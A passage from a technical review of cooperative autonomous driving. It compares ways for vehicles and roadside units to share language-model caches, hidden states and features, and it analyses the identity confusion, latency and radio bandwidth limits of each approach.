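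### LACO against sentences and visual features

The main comparison used routes in CARLA's Town05 where pedestrians and cyclists emerge from hidden places. In the language version, each car described in writing the objects around it, the risks, other road users' intentions and its own best action, and the other car added this text to its input. In the visual version, the cars exchanged the tokens that their networks compute from camera images. In the full-cache version, they exchanged KV caches without LACO's selection and depth cut. The table gives the second car's driving scores. LMDrive appears three times because Chen and colleagues ran it with three language models.

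| Model | No sharing | Language | Visual features | Full cache | LACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 25.91 | 27.19 | 29.88 | 27.09 | 32.65 |
| SimLingo | 23.35 | 26.14 | 27.24 | 23.48 | 29.22 |
| LMDrive (LLaMA) | 19.82 | 24.41 | 29.09 | 25.41 | 30.54 |
| LMDrive (LLaVA) | 23.47 | 24.46 | 27.61 | 24.72 | 30.13 |
| LMDrive (Vicuna) | 17.30 | 24.25 | 26.52 | 25.85 | 31.41 |

LACO has the highest score in every row. It beats sharing visual features by 1.5 to 4.9 points, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. ORION's first car scored 4.0 points higher with LACO than with visual features and 8.8 points higher than without sharing. LACO also took far less time than writing sentences and sent less data than sharing visual features.

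On average, sharing full caches did not make driving worse than sharing nothing. Identity confusion seems to have cancelled much of the benefit of sharing, and nearly all of it for SimLingo. With full caches, the first SimLingo car completed 54.7 percent of its routes, compared with 56.7 percent without sharing, and the second completed 41.1 percent, compared with 51.6 percent. Needless stops could have caused these drops, because the benchmark ends a route when a car stays almost stationary for more than 30 seconds. Collisions and wrong turns could also have contributed, but the paper does not break the failures down.

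Chen and colleagues write that LACO significantly reduced collision rates, but they publish only driving scores and route completion. Dividing the driving score by route completion gives a rough infraction multiplier. For both ORION cars, it is 0.51 both with LACO and without sharing, so the higher score with LACO comes from completing more of the route. The cars covered about 30 percent more distance for the same penalty, which suggests fewer infractions per kilometre.

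### Guidance from a roadside model

A roadside unit does not drive, so it has no braking or turning to pass on. *DH-VLM* (Song, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a roadside model with 7 billion parameters to guide a car whose model has 0.5 billion.

The car sends the roadside unit features of what it has sensed, and the unit combines them with its own. The large model processes the result, and the unit takes hidden states from eight of its intermediate layers. If hₗᵢ is the vector of token i in layer l, the message is based on

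z = Σₗ αₗ Σᵢ βₗᵢ hₗᵢ.

The unit uses learned weights β to emphasize important tokens and learned weights α to emphasize important layers. It then combines the results from five time steps to make the message more stable.

The car first works out a plan from its own observations. When guidance arrives, a small adapter converts it to the format of the car's own hidden states, attention combines the two, and the car runs its model a second time. Without guidance, it keeps the first plan.

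Training is another difference from LACO. The parts that produce and receive the guidance train together, so the car learns how to use it. The roadside model first trains on more than 80,000 questions and answers. Some of the questions are about what would happen if the receiving car, placed in the roadside unit's coordinates, followed various paths. The guidance therefore concerns the receiver's situation, not the sender's.

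In tests on recorded data from real intersections, the planned path was on average 1.87 metres from the recorded one over five seconds, compared with 2.19 metres for LangCoop, which sends text, and 2.87 metres for V2X-VLM, which sends images. The share of planned paths that would have led to a collision was 0.19 percent, compared with 0.51 percent for LangCoop and 0.26 percent for V2X-VLM.

Song and colleagues also tested guidance of varying quality, which they judged by how far the roadside model's suggested paths were from the recorded ones. Each cell gives the car's path error in metres and its collision rate in percent.

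| Roadside model's error after 5 seconds | Guidance as text | Guidance as hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 m | 1.83 / 0.17 | 1.87 / 0.19 |
| 2 to 4 m | 2.48 / 0.54 | 1.98 / 0.28 |
| Over 4 m | 5.66 / 2.38 | 2.19 / 0.56 |

Good text was as useful as good hidden states, but poor text did much more damage than poor hidden states. The paper lists 2.89 metres and 0.53 percent for a car without guidance. These figures match those of OpenDriveVLA, a separate system in the main comparison, so they may not describe DH-VLM's own car with the guidance switched off.

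Using only the final layer's hidden states raised the path error from 1.87 to 2.06 metres and the collision rate from 0.19 to 0.32 percent, which gives some support to Chen and colleagues' warning about deep layers. However, that version used one layer instead of eight, and the researchers did not test a single intermediate layer.

All these results come from recorded data, a limit that Song and colleagues acknowledge. This limit matters because a system with low path error can still drive poorly in closed-loop tests. In *Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, the same group's earlier system, UniMM-V2X, had the lowest path error of all the systems compared, at 1.03 metres, but its closed-loop driving score was 49.26, against 76.02 for the best system.

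DH-VLM removes the most obvious source of identity confusion, since the roadside unit that sends the guidance has no driving decision of its own. It is unknown whether this avoids the problem in practice, because the test of poor guidance used inaccurate advice for the right car rather than accurate advice for another car. If two cars wait at the same intersection and one receives guidance meant for the other, it could make the same mistake as a car using LACO's full-cache baseline. Guidance goes only from the roadside unit to the cars, but the unit also needs features and a position from each car it advises.

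### Lost identity, unfamiliar input or too much weight

As of December 2026, no other group appears to have repeated Chen and colleagues' full-cache test with driving policies. Experiments with language models and other driving systems help assess three possible causes.

Chen and colleagues' explanation is that the receiver loses track of whose situation the cache describes, since a KV cache doesn't record which car produced it. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of communication between language models, says that a model that receives a cache can continue as if it had processed the sender's context itself. This is useful when two models work on one task, but two cars have different positions and routes. The LACO tests fit this explanation, because cars that shared visual features, preceded by a tag naming the source car, drove better than cars that shared full caches. But the tag may not be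 the reason, because visual features also pass through all the receiver's layers, which can interpret them in light of the receiver's own situation.

A label does not always prevent the failure. In *When Goals Leak Across Relationships*, Gupta, Krier and Matlin (2026) had a language model advise two clients with opposing goals, such as keeping money available and locking it up for growth. Both conversations shared one KV cache, and each message named its client. Of the 150 decisions that the model got right when it served the client alone, it departed from the current client's goal in 22 percent when the cache was shared, and it chose what the other client wanted in 11.3 percent.

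The cache still contained information about which client each goal belonged to. A simple classifier could identify the client almost perfectly from a goal's keys and values in the middle layers. Gupta and colleagues then set the values for the other client's goal to zero in those layers. In a larger set, this corrected 23 of 166 wrong decisions and made none of the right ones wrong. The model therefore had access to information about each goal's owner, but the wrong goal still influenced some of its decisions. The researchers cannot tell whether the model linked goals to the wrong client, retrieved the wrong goal, or linked both goals correctly but was influenced by both. The failure also occurred when the model reprocessed the whole conversation as text, so it is not specific to stored caches.

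Another possibility is that the received cache is unlike anything the network processed in training. *KVCOMM* (2025) reports that the keys and values for the same text can vary substantially with the text before it, so reusing them without adjustment is unreliable. Keys also encode a token's position in the sequence. When *Agent Primitives* (2026) joins two models' caches, it renumbers these positions to form one continuous sequence. Chen and colleagues describe no such step.

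A model can still use an unfamiliar cache. In *Close Enough is Nowhere Near*, Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) gave one copy of a language model a passage with the answer to a question blanked out, and gave a second copy the full passage. The first copy answered 18 percent of questions correctly on its own. Replacing its cache with one built from the second copy's cache gave at most 20 percent with any of the eight methods tested. But when the first copy kept its own cache and also attended to the second copy's, it reached 55.5 percent without any training. Adapting how it searches the combined cache raised this to 69.5 percent. LACO also adds the received cache to the car's own, and both cars run the same model. The language task was easier in one respect, because the first copy was supposed to adopt the second copy's information.

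Training seems to teach a receiver which messages are relevant. In the household experiment by Du and colleagues, the receiver did not distinguish matching from mismatched hidden states for roughly the first 2,000 training steps. Training can also make a model depend on the format of its input. *CoVLM-Bench* tested a planner trained on pairs of car and roadside images. Its final position error rose from 4.91 metres with the correct roadside image to 4.98 metres with one from a different scene and 5.78 metres with none. The wrong image still moved the planned waypoints by 0.73 metres on average, so an irrelevant message can change a car's plans with little effect on the average error.

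The third possible cause is that received tokens get too much weight. Attention weights add up to 1, so every received token takes some attention away from the car's own tokens. If a car has 1,000 tokens and receives another 1,000 with equal scores, half of its attention goes to the received tokens. If the received tokens each score one point higher, their share is 73 percent. With 300 received tokens and equal scores, it is 23 percent.

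LACO's results offer some support for this. When the cars shared all layers, those that sent 30 percent of their tokens scored 0.5 to 3.9 points higher than those that sent full caches, for both cars and all three models in the depth test. When they shared only the first 10 percent of layers, the number of tokens sent made little difference. The full-cache figures come from a separate table, and the two versions may differ in other ways. Deng and colleagues found a similar effect with more senders. When four senders' caches were available and only one contained the answer, an untrained reader did worse than with no sender.

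Excessive weight has the most direct support of the three explanations, since Chen and colleagues observed it in the network's attention. But the other two could be its cause. A network might give received tokens too much weight because it cannot distinguish them from its own car's tokens, or because their unfamiliar keys happen to produce high scores.

### An experiment to separate the causes

A useful test would need some scenes where the hazard lies only in the sender's path, so the receiver should keep driving, and others where the hazard is in the receiver's path but hidden from it, so the receiver should brake. It would have to count correct stops as well as false ones, because a car that ignores all messages never makes a false stop. Li and colleagues tested CoSel on scenes of the first kind, in which a pedestrian walks away along the sidewalk. CoSel took 13.9 seconds to complete them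 and its planner alone took 13.8, so the irrelevant pedestrian caused almost no delay.

Researchers could pause each scene at the same moment and run the policy with and without the message, which would show directly whether the message caused the stop. They could then compare the full-cache version with four variations:

| Variation | What would support each cause |
|---|---|
| Send a cache from an empty street | If driving still gets worse, the sender's decision is not the cause, which leaves unfamiliar input or too much weight |
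| Limit the received tokens' share of attention, without training | Fewer false stops and as many correct ones would point to too much weight |
| Train the receiver on caches without labels | Fewer false stops at the same share of attention would point to unfamiliar input |
| Give the receiver the same training, with the sender's identity and position attached | A further improvement would point to lost identity |

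The limit on attention needs only a small change to the network. If b is added to the score of every received token, and all scores are otherwise equal, the received share is

Nᵣeᵇ / (Nₑ + Nᵣeᵇ),

where Nₑ is the number of the car's own tokens and Nᵣ the number it receives. With 1,000 of each, b = −1.39 reduces the share from 50 to 20 percent. Applying the limit separately to shallow, middle and deep layers would also test whether depth matters once the amount of received information no longer varies with it.

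## Latency: acting on old information

A message can be accurate and meant for the right car but still arrive too late. A vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves 1.4 metres in 0.1 seconds, the interval between two sweeps of a typical lidar. It moves 6 metres in 0.43 seconds, the longest time LACO's cars needed to exchange KV caches, and 111 metres in the roughly 8 seconds that 7-billion-parameter models need to exchange sentences. If the ego car treats a reported position as current, it misjudges the gap by the distance the other vehicle has moved in the meantime.

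### Where the time goes

The delay starts when a sensor registers an object and ends when the receiving car responds. The figures below, in milliseconds (ms), come from different systems, so their sum is only a rough estimate of the total delay.

- Sensing: a lidar that turns ten times a second takes 100 ms per sweep, so its oldest points are 100 ms old when the sweep ends.
- Encoding: COOPERNAUT takes 90 ms on a desktop graphics card, 80 ms of it for encoding, as Cui and colleagues report. *Assemble the Puzzle* (2025) gives 48 to 75 ms for an unoptimised pipeline that encodes, combines and detects on an automotive computer with no other work to do.
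- Queueing: the message waits for a free radio channel. Studies rarely time this wait separately. According to *Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement* (2026), waiting and fixed overheads dominate the delay for messages under about 2 kilobytes on Wi-Fi-based radio, so shrinking a small message further saves little time.
- Transmission: *Latency Components in 5G for Edge Application Discovery and Proximity Services* (2026) cites measured averages of about 25 ms for C-V2X and 10 ms for Europe's Wi-Fi-based system. Large messages take much longer.
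- Pooling: COOPERNAUT has 10 ms left after encoding, in which it combines the messages and chooses an action.
- Acting: the nearest figure comes from remote driving. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports a median of 311 ms between the remote driver's steering movement and the vehicle's over 5G, and 318 ms over 4G. These figures include the network, so a car that steers itself should respond faster.

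A 100 ms sensor sweep, COOPERNAUT's 90 ms and a 25 ms radio link add up to 215 ms. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 3 metres in that time before it starts to respond. The ego car has to sense, encode and act even without messages, so sharing mainly adds queueing and transmission time.

With larger messages, transmission accounts for most of the delay. In *CooperScene*, Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026) put C-V2X radios on three cars and a roadside unit and calculated how long six feature-sharing detectors would need to deliver their messages. The fastest, CoSDH, needed 298 ms with one partner and 893 ms with three, because the partners share the channel. V2VNet needed over 100 seconds with three. With unlimited bandwidth, V2VNet's detection score rose from 0.55 with the roadside unit as its only partner to 0.81 with all three partners. Over the real link, it fell from 0.43 to 0.32.

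Object lists can also be late. In *Bandwidth-adaptive Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), detecting objects on board and sending a collective perception message took 198.9 ms, even after the researchers reduced the network's numerical precision to speed it up.

### Sentences against hidden states

Chen and colleagues timed three kinds of message between driving models. The table gives the delay in milliseconds.

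| Model | Parameters (billions) | Sentences | Visual features | KV caches (LACO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 7 | 7,802 | 82 | 430 |
| SimLingo | 0.5 | 1,300 | 52 | 382 |
| LMDrive, three versions | 7 | 8,021–8,509 | 95 | 203–215 |

Sentences are slow to generate because a language model needs a pass through the network for every token, whereas LACO needs only ten passes in all. Smaller models narrow the gap. For example, the compact version of CoopReflect took less than half a second per decision.

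These times can't include transmission over a realistic vehicle radio. ORION's visual features are 8.2 megabytes, and sending them in 82 ms would require about 800 megabits per second, over a hundred times the C-V2X rate that Cui and colleagues measured. At that measured rate, ORION's KV cache would take more than 5 extra seconds and lose most of its advantage over sending sentences. LMDrive's much smaller cache would take only about 0.2 extra seconds.

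### Several rounds, or a server in between

Systems such as CommNet and TarMAC can exchange messages several times before the cars act. With R rounds, the total delay is

sensing + encoding + R × (queueing + transmission + pooling) + acting.

If one exchange takes 35 ms, three take 105 ms. Features as large as CoSDH's take 298 ms per transmission, so three rounds take about 0.9 seconds even with a single partner. Each round also has to wait for the slowest sender or go ahead without it. If each of nine messages has an independent 5 percent chance of being late, at least one is late in 37 percent of rounds. TarMAC's second round added no delay in the traffic junction task because the simulated cars did not move between rounds.

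A request is also an exchange that takes time. In CoSDH, the receiver first tells the sender which regions it needs, and the sender saves time by encoding its data meanwhile. *Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement* argues that this works only if the channel is free at the right moment.

A central server adds a return trip, because the data have to travel up to the server and back down to a car. *Latency-Aware Digital Twin-Assisted Cooperative Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) expresses the time left for the upward trip as

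time limit − feature extraction − fusion − downward trip.

If the limit is 300 ms and encoding takes 80 ms, fusion 10 ms and the downward trip 25 ms, the upward trip can take at most 185 ms. Direct V2V needs only one trip.

Sending messages through a server isn't always slower than sending them directly, however. *Direct-V2X Support with 5G Network-based Communications* (2026) cites controlled 5G trials with a mean delay of 7.8 ms between vehicles and a server at the edge of the network, less than the 25 ms measured for direct C-V2X. In *Real-World Deployment of Cloud-based Autonomous Mobility Systems for Outdoor and Indoor Environments* (2025), 14 outdoor sensor units sent 839,951 messages to a cloud server over 5G. About 99 percent arrived within 100 ms, which includes the time to process the sensor data but not the trip from the server to a car. *SwarmDrive* (2026) compares 510 ms for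 a cloud service with 151 ms for language messages sent directly between cars, but these figures come from a model of a future 6G link rather than from measurements.

### When a "clear" message expires

The hidden-car example also applies to old messages. In that example, going is worth 1 when the lanes are clear and −10 when they are not, and waiting is worth 0. Suppose the third car correctly reported "clear", but the report has since become false with probability q. Going now has an expected value of 1 − 11q, so the ego car should wait once q exceeds 1/11.

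How quickly q rises depends on the traffic. If vehicles enter the dangerous stretch at random, one every ten seconds on average, the probability that at least one has entered after t seconds is q = 1 − e^(−t/10).

| Age of the message (seconds) | Probability that it is now false | Value of going |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 0.89 |
| 0.43 | 4.2% | 0.54 |
| 0.893 | 8.5% | 0.06 |
| 8 | 55.1% | −5.06 |

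The message expires after 0.95 seconds. CoSDH's features from three partners would arrive just before that, when they are worth almost nothing.

A report that covers a longer stretch of road stays valid for longer. Suppose the third car can see that the lanes are empty for 100 metres, and the turn takes 4 seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, a vehicle just beyond that stretch takes 7.2 seconds to arrive, so the ego car can safely start its turn up to 3.2 seconds after the observation, provided nobody is speeding.

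An old warning is less dangerous than an old "clear". If the hidden car has already passed, the ego car waits unnecessarily and loses 1, whereas it can lose 10 by acting on a false "clear". A sensible policy therefore discards reports of empty lanes sooner than reports of danger. This is harder with a hidden state, which may combine information about a parked truck that will stay for an hour and a cyclist who will be gone in two seconds.

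### Cut-offs and tolerance in shared-feature systems

The simplest protection is a time limit. *VeriFuse* (2026), which shares detected objects and selected sensor evidence, ignores messages more than 300 ms old and uses only the car's own detections instead. At a delay of 300 ms, V2X-ViT's detection score fell by 18 percent, while VeriFuse scored 0.622, slightly above the 0.612 of a car without messages. The limit was too long for a faster version of VeriFuse, which fell to 0.598 at 300 ms and recovered at 500 ms, when the cut-off took effect.

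In DH-VLM, a roadside model guides a car, and the car plans alone if guidance is more than 500 ms late. Song and colleagues also varied how often guidance arrived. The car's average path error was 1.80 metres with guidance at every planning step, 1.87 metres at every fifth step and 2.21 metres at every tenth. The corresponding collision rates were 0.13, 0.19 and 0.29 percent. Computing guidance at every step was too slow in practice.

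Some planners appear to tolerate long delays. In *Defer to Plan*, a 600 ms delay raised the path error by 2.3 percent, compared with 2.8 percent for CoDriving. *OmniV2X* (2026) reports an average error of 0.853 metres with 500 ms of added delay, close to its error without the delay. But the survey *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (2025) reports that, on a widely used set of road recordings, the advantage of shared perception drops sharply once the delay exceeds 100 ms, leaving cars about as well off as they would be without messages.

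These results are compatible. A planner that ignores its messages loses nothing when they are late, and *Defer to Plan* attributes its tolerance of delay partly to relying more on the car's own features. An average over many scenes also hides the few in which a message matters. A better test is how much of the benefit over driving alone remains when messages are late. *Towards Collaborative Autonomous Driving* (2024), which introduced CoDriving, measured this in closed-loop simulation. With a 600 ms delay, CoDriving still drove better than a car without messages, while the other sharing methods had fallen to that car's level.

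### Predicting a feature forward in time

Instead of discarding a late feature, a system can estimate what it would be now. In the simplest form, if F(t₀) is the feature map at the time of sensing and V is its estimated rate of change, then

F(t) ≈ F(t₀) + (t − t₀) × V.

*CoopTrack* (2025) uses a learned version of this idea for features that each describe one object. With a 500 ms delay, it reduced the loss in detection accuracy from 15.3 to 3.8 percent.

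Prediction fails when traffic does something unexpected. A vehicle at a steady 50 kilometres an hour moves 12.5 metres in 0.9 seconds, but only 9.7 metres if it brakes hard. The receiver cannot tell which of its predictions are wrong, whereas the sender has newer sensor data. Yang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Fresh, Not Full*, use this difference in a method called Mirror-JEPA:

1. Copy: the sender keeps an exact copy of the features that the receiver currently holds.
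2. Predict: both run the same network on those features to predict the present ones.
3. Check: the sender compares the prediction with its own fresh features, cell by cell, on an overhead grid.
4. Choose: for each cell, the receiver should keep the old feature, clear it, use the prediction or accept a new feature.
5. Send: the sender transmits these choices and any new features. Approving a prediction takes about 1 byte, compared with 12 for a new feature.

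Yang and colleagues replayed the *CooperScene* recordings with CoSDH's features arriving eight frames late. The delay lowered the detection score from 70.3 to 54.4, and Mirror-JEPA raised it to 68.9. The late features also produced "ghosts", vehicles detected where they no longer were. Mirror-JEPA produced about 90 percent fewer ghosts than a simpler method that sent the same amount of data.

Mirror-JEPA's checking loop provided 75 to 94 percent of its gain over the simpler method, while the prediction network added at most 0.73 points. When the receiver applied predictions without the sender's approval, the detection score fell by 6.7 points, even though the predicted features were on average about twice as close to the correct ones.

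The choice of which cells to update also mattered. Updating the cells that had changed most recovered about 80 percent of the accuracy lost to delay, using 6 percent of the data. Updating the cells where the detector was most confident recovered less than 5 percent, because a confidently detected parked car needs no update. Sending more data could lower accuracy if it made the update late. An update with 11.3 percent of the data arrived one frame late and scored 5.4 points lower than one with 6.1 percent that arrived on time.

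The method assumes that both cars know their exact relative position and that the sender knows when each message arrives. The sender also needs a separate copy of the message for every receiver. The results concern detection, so they do not show how much more safely a car would drive.

Other researchers are more cautious about prediction. *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (2026) keeps the late feature, shifts it to allow for the cars' positions, and adds only a limited learned correction, because motion estimates can be wrong. *CoAnchor* (2026) combined an existing correction for position errors with one for delay and found no consistent gain, because the remaining position errors carried over into the prediction and could create ghosts. In *Spatiotemporal Feature Alignment and Weighted Fusion in Collaborative Perception* (2026), compensation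 worked well for delays up to about 0.3 seconds but much less well at 0.7 seconds.

### Training policies on late messages

A policy can also learn to use late messages if it receives them in training. *CoDe* (2025) warns that messages from different times can make an unprepared team perform worse than it would without communication.

Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, compare a late message with two alternatives: no message, and the same message on time. In the hidden-car example, a "clear" that is 0.43 seconds old is worth 0.54 more than silence and 0.46 less than a fresh report. They also prove an upper limit on the reward lost to delay:

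loss ≤ (2Rₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)) × E[Σₜ γᵗ √(Dₜ/2)].

Here Rₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step, γ is the discount factor, and Dₜ measures how far the late message shifts the receiver's action probabilities from those a timely message would produce. If the probabilities never change, delay causes no loss. The limit is loose because the factor in front is 2,000 when Rₘₐₓ = 10 and γ = 0.99.

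In their system, senders predict their own future observations and include them in the message. In a pursuit game with delays of one to five steps, performance improved as senders predicted further ahead, up to five steps, then declined as prediction errors accumulated. None of the tests involved driving. *Decoupled Delay Compensation* (2026) leaves the policy's training unchanged and adds an estimator that infers the present situation from late messages.

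Sending a plan has a similar effect, because a two-second plan that arrives half a second late still covers the present. *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing* (2026) tested this with two and three vehicles following one another, with delays added deliberately. When cars shared only their current status, errors in matching speed rose by up to 100 percent at delays above 100 ms, and rear-end collisions became frequent above about one second. Cars that shared their intentions were much less sensitive to delay.

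### RSR-RSMARL: from measured delay to model cars

In *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) measured the delay on physical cars, trained policies with delay in CARLA, and then ran those policies on the cars without further training. Their system, RSR-RSMARL, shares observations such as positions, speeds and detected obstacles, not hidden states.

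The Wi-Fi link between the model cars sent messages five times a second with a delay of 10 to 20 ms. The researchers put the delay of production vehicle networks at 50 to 200 ms, so they also trained policies with longer delays. Some policies received every message a fixed number of steps late, while for others the delay varied between zero and five steps.

Each policy chooses a manoeuvre, such as changing lane or braking, and a safety filter checks the resulting command. The filter uses a function h that is positive when the car is safe, and looks for the command closest to the original that satisfies

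rate of change of h ≥ −γh,

where γ is now a constant that sets how quickly the car may approach the limit. Suppose h is the gap to the next car minus a safety margin of 10 metres, and γ is 1 per second. With a gap of 15 metres, h is 5, so the gap may shrink by at most 5 metres per second. To allow for old position data, the filter widens the margin. With a margin of 11 metres, the limit falls to 4 metres per second.

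The table gives the CARLA results from 50 test episodes. A higher return means more efficient driving. MPC is a controller that plans several steps ahead, and PID is a simpler one that corrects current errors.

| Version | Delay in steps | Collisions | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, MPC | 1 | 0 | 120.23 |
| Full system, MPC | 2 | 2 | 125.18 |
| Full system, MPC | 5 | 1 | 161.90 |
| Full system, MPC | 0–5, varying | 0 | 139.71 |
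| Full system, PID | 2 | 2 | 129.52 |
| Full system, PID | 0–5, varying | 0 | 124.18 |
| Trained with random variations | 2 | 10 | 95.07 |
| Earlier system without delay in training | 2 | 15 | 75.65 |
| No safety filter | 2 | 42 | 28.84 |
| No safety filter or robust training | 2 | 45 | 25.26 |

With a two-step delay, removing the filter raised collisions from 2 to 42, while switching between fixed and varying delays changed the count by at most 2. The earlier system, which has a filter but was trained without delay, had 15 collisions, so training with delay seems to help. The differences among the full versions are too small to rank them. The return was higher with a five-step delay than with a one-step delay, but this may reflect variation between training runs, since a longer delay should not make driving easier.

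One-tenth-scale cars drove on two indoor tracks with zero, one or two obstacles. The full system had no collisions in any condition. Without the filter, there were one to three collisions in each condition, and without communication, there was one in each condition with obstacles. With PID control, cars without communication took 7 to 14 percent longer than the full system trained on varying delays. In dense traffic, communication reduced the share of decisions in which the filter intervened from 18.7 to 11.4 percent, so the messages helped the policy itself choose safe actions.

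The track tests did not reproduce the delays of a busy road network. Messages went out five times a second, so the newest data could be up to 220 ms old, and most of that age came from the interval between messages. With the same interval and a network delay of 200 ms, data could be 400 ms old. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 5.6 metres in that time.

Cars that share hidden states could train with delayed messages in the same way, but they could not use those messages for the safety filter, because it calculates h from positions and speeds in known units, which a pooled hidden state does not provide. Each car would have to run the filter on its own sensor data or receive its neighbours' positions in a separate conventional message.

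## Bandwidth: fitting hidden states onto vehicle radio

Cars within radio range share one channel, which carries a limited amount of data per second. Cui and colleagues measured this limit for COOPERNAUT by mounting three DSRC radios and three C-V2X radios on moving vehicles and transmitting continuously. DSRC, the older system based on Wi-Fi, carried at most 2.0 megabits per second (Mbit/s). C-V2X, which uses cellular technology, carried 7.2 Mbit/s. Both lost less than 5 percent of packets. The researchers list ordinary Wi-Fi at about 200 or 900 Mbit/s, depending on the version, but with losses above 90 percent because it is not designed for moving vehicles.

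A rate of 7.2 Mbit/s allows 90 kilobytes (kB) in the tenth of a second between two lidar sweeps. All the cars in range have to fit their messages into those 90 kB, along with the standard position messages and warnings.

Newer radios are designed to carry more data. *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language* (2025) lists channels up to 100 megahertz wide for 5G-based vehicle radio below 6 gigahertz, and multi-gigabit rates at much higher frequencies. These figures are specifications rather than measurements between moving cars, and the US band for vehicle radio is only 30 megahertz wide. The paper concludes that sentences and object lists fit all three types of radio it compares, whereas neural features "greatly exceed practical bandwidth limits". Whether neural features exceed those limits depends on the system, because published messages differ in size by a factor of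 more than 20,000.

### From 200 bytes to 5 megabytes

The table assumes four bytes per number and leaves out packet headers. The last column gives the time one message occupies a C-V2X channel at 7.2 Mbit/s.

| System | Contents | Size | Time on the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 50 numbers × 4 bytes | 200 bytes | 0.2 ms |
| COOPERNAUT | 128 keypoints × (128 + 3) numbers × 4 bytes | 67 kB | 75 ms |
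| LACO with SimLingo | Selected KV cache | 103 kB | 114 ms |
| CALL | Average data per 0.1 seconds | 106 kB | 118 ms |
| LACO with LMDrive | Selected KV cache | 179 kB | 199 ms |
| Full lidar sweep | 65,536 points × 3 numbers × 4 bytes | 786 kB | 874 ms |
| LACO with ORION | Selected KV cache | 4,881 kB | 5.4 s |

At ten messages a second, one COOPERNAUT sender needs 5.4 Mbit/s. Cui and colleagues give 5.10, apparently because they count 1,048,576 bits to the megabit. One sender fits on the channel, but the ego car takes messages from three. *Selective Communication for Cooperative Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* puts the total for three at 15.30 Mbit/s, more than twice the measured capacity. Without compression, three senders could each transmit only about 4.5 times a second. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 32 would reduce the total to about 4 Mbit/s, but the lower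 precision might make the cars drive worse. Cui and colleagues tried a smaller message, with a 32 by 32 representation instead of 128 by 128, and found it too coarse for good driving.

Encoding also makes COOPERNAUT's message larger than the encoder's input. Before encoding, each car thins its sweep to 2,048 points, which would take 25 kB to send. The full sweep that Cui and colleagues use for comparison is 32 times as large. Their main results don't include cars sending the thinned points, so the features have not been shown to be the best use of the available data rate.

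CALL's average of 106 kB every tenth of a second comes to 8.5 Mbit/s, slightly more than the channel can carry. According to Wang and colleagues, sharing with every car in a 230-vehicle system would take 5.417 MB every tenth of a second, or 433 Mbit/s. If all 230 messages are the same size, each is about 24 kB and CALL's average equals only four or five messages, so most of its saving would come from having fewer senders.

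### Adding the radio to published delays

Chen and colleagues do not state a link rate for LACO, and their published delays leave out most or all of the time it would take to send a message over a realistic vehicle radio. The table adds that time, in seconds, at 7.2 Mbit/s.

| Model | Message | Reported delay | With C-V2X transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | Sentences | 7.80 | 7.80 |
| ORION | Visual features | 0.08 | 9.20 |
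| ORION | LACO | 0.43 | 5.85 |
| SimLingo | Sentences | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| SimLingo | Visual features | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| SimLingo | LACO | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| LMDrive (LLaMA) | Sentences | 8.51 | 8.51 |
| LMDrive (LLaMA) | Visual features | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| LMDrive (LLaMA) | LACO | 0.22 | 0.41 |

Visual features have the shortest reported delay for every model. When radio transmission time is included, LACO is fastest for all three, and ORION's visual features arrive later than its sentences. These estimates are optimistic because they assume each message has the whole channel. When both cars send at once, transmission takes up to twice as long.

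The same correction applies to any simulation that delivers messages instantly. It adds the message size divided by the link rate to the delay. This is negligible for CommNet's 200 bytes, but for a message of several megabytes the added delay can make the system unusable.

### More cars on one channel

The total load from N cars, each producing data at a rate b, depends on how the messages travel. The table gives the load in Mbit/s for ten cars that each send ten messages a second, assuming that a server's pooled vector is the same size as one car's message.

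| Arrangement | Load | CommNet, b = 0.016 | COOPERNAUT, b = 5.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each car broadcasts once to all | N × b | 0.16 | 54 |
| Each car sends a separate message to every other | N(N − 1) × b | 1.44 | 483 |
| A server returns one pooled vector to all | (N + 1) × b | 0.18 | 59 |
| A server returns a different vector to each | 2N × b | 0.32 | 107 |

With a server, every car still has to upload its own message, so the total does not fall. However, each car no longer has to receive and pool nine messages, and the uploads can use the cellular network instead of the V2V channel. With CommNet's average, the server can send every car the same vector, since each car can subtract its own contribution, but attention weights differ between receivers, so attention requires a separate vector for each car.

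Messages tailored to individual receivers can be shorter, but they give up the main advantage of broadcasting, which is that one transmission reaches every receiver. In a group of ten cars, each car has nine receivers, so a tailored message reduces the load only if it is less than a ninth the size of the common one.

### IC3Net: a gate that decides when to send

The simplest way to send less is to stay silent at times. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, introduced IC3Net, which adds a gate to CommNet. Each car j computes a value g of 0 or 1 from its hidden state, and the average includes only the cars with an open gate:

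gⱼᵗ⁺¹ = f(hⱼᵗ)

cⱼᵗ⁺¹ = (1 / (J − 1)) × C Σ gᵢᵗ⁺¹ hᵢᵗ⁺¹, summed over all cars i other than j.

The gate's choice between 0 and 1 passes no gradient, so the gate learns from reward alone. A hidden state in the experiments has 128 numbers, or 512 bytes.

Singh and colleagues examined the gate in a game where predators search a grid for a stationary prey. The predators communicated nearly all the time when each earned more if others also reached the prey. When they had to split the reward, they rarely communicated, and they stopped once they reached the prey. The prey, which was trained alongside them and could also send messages, learned to stay silent.

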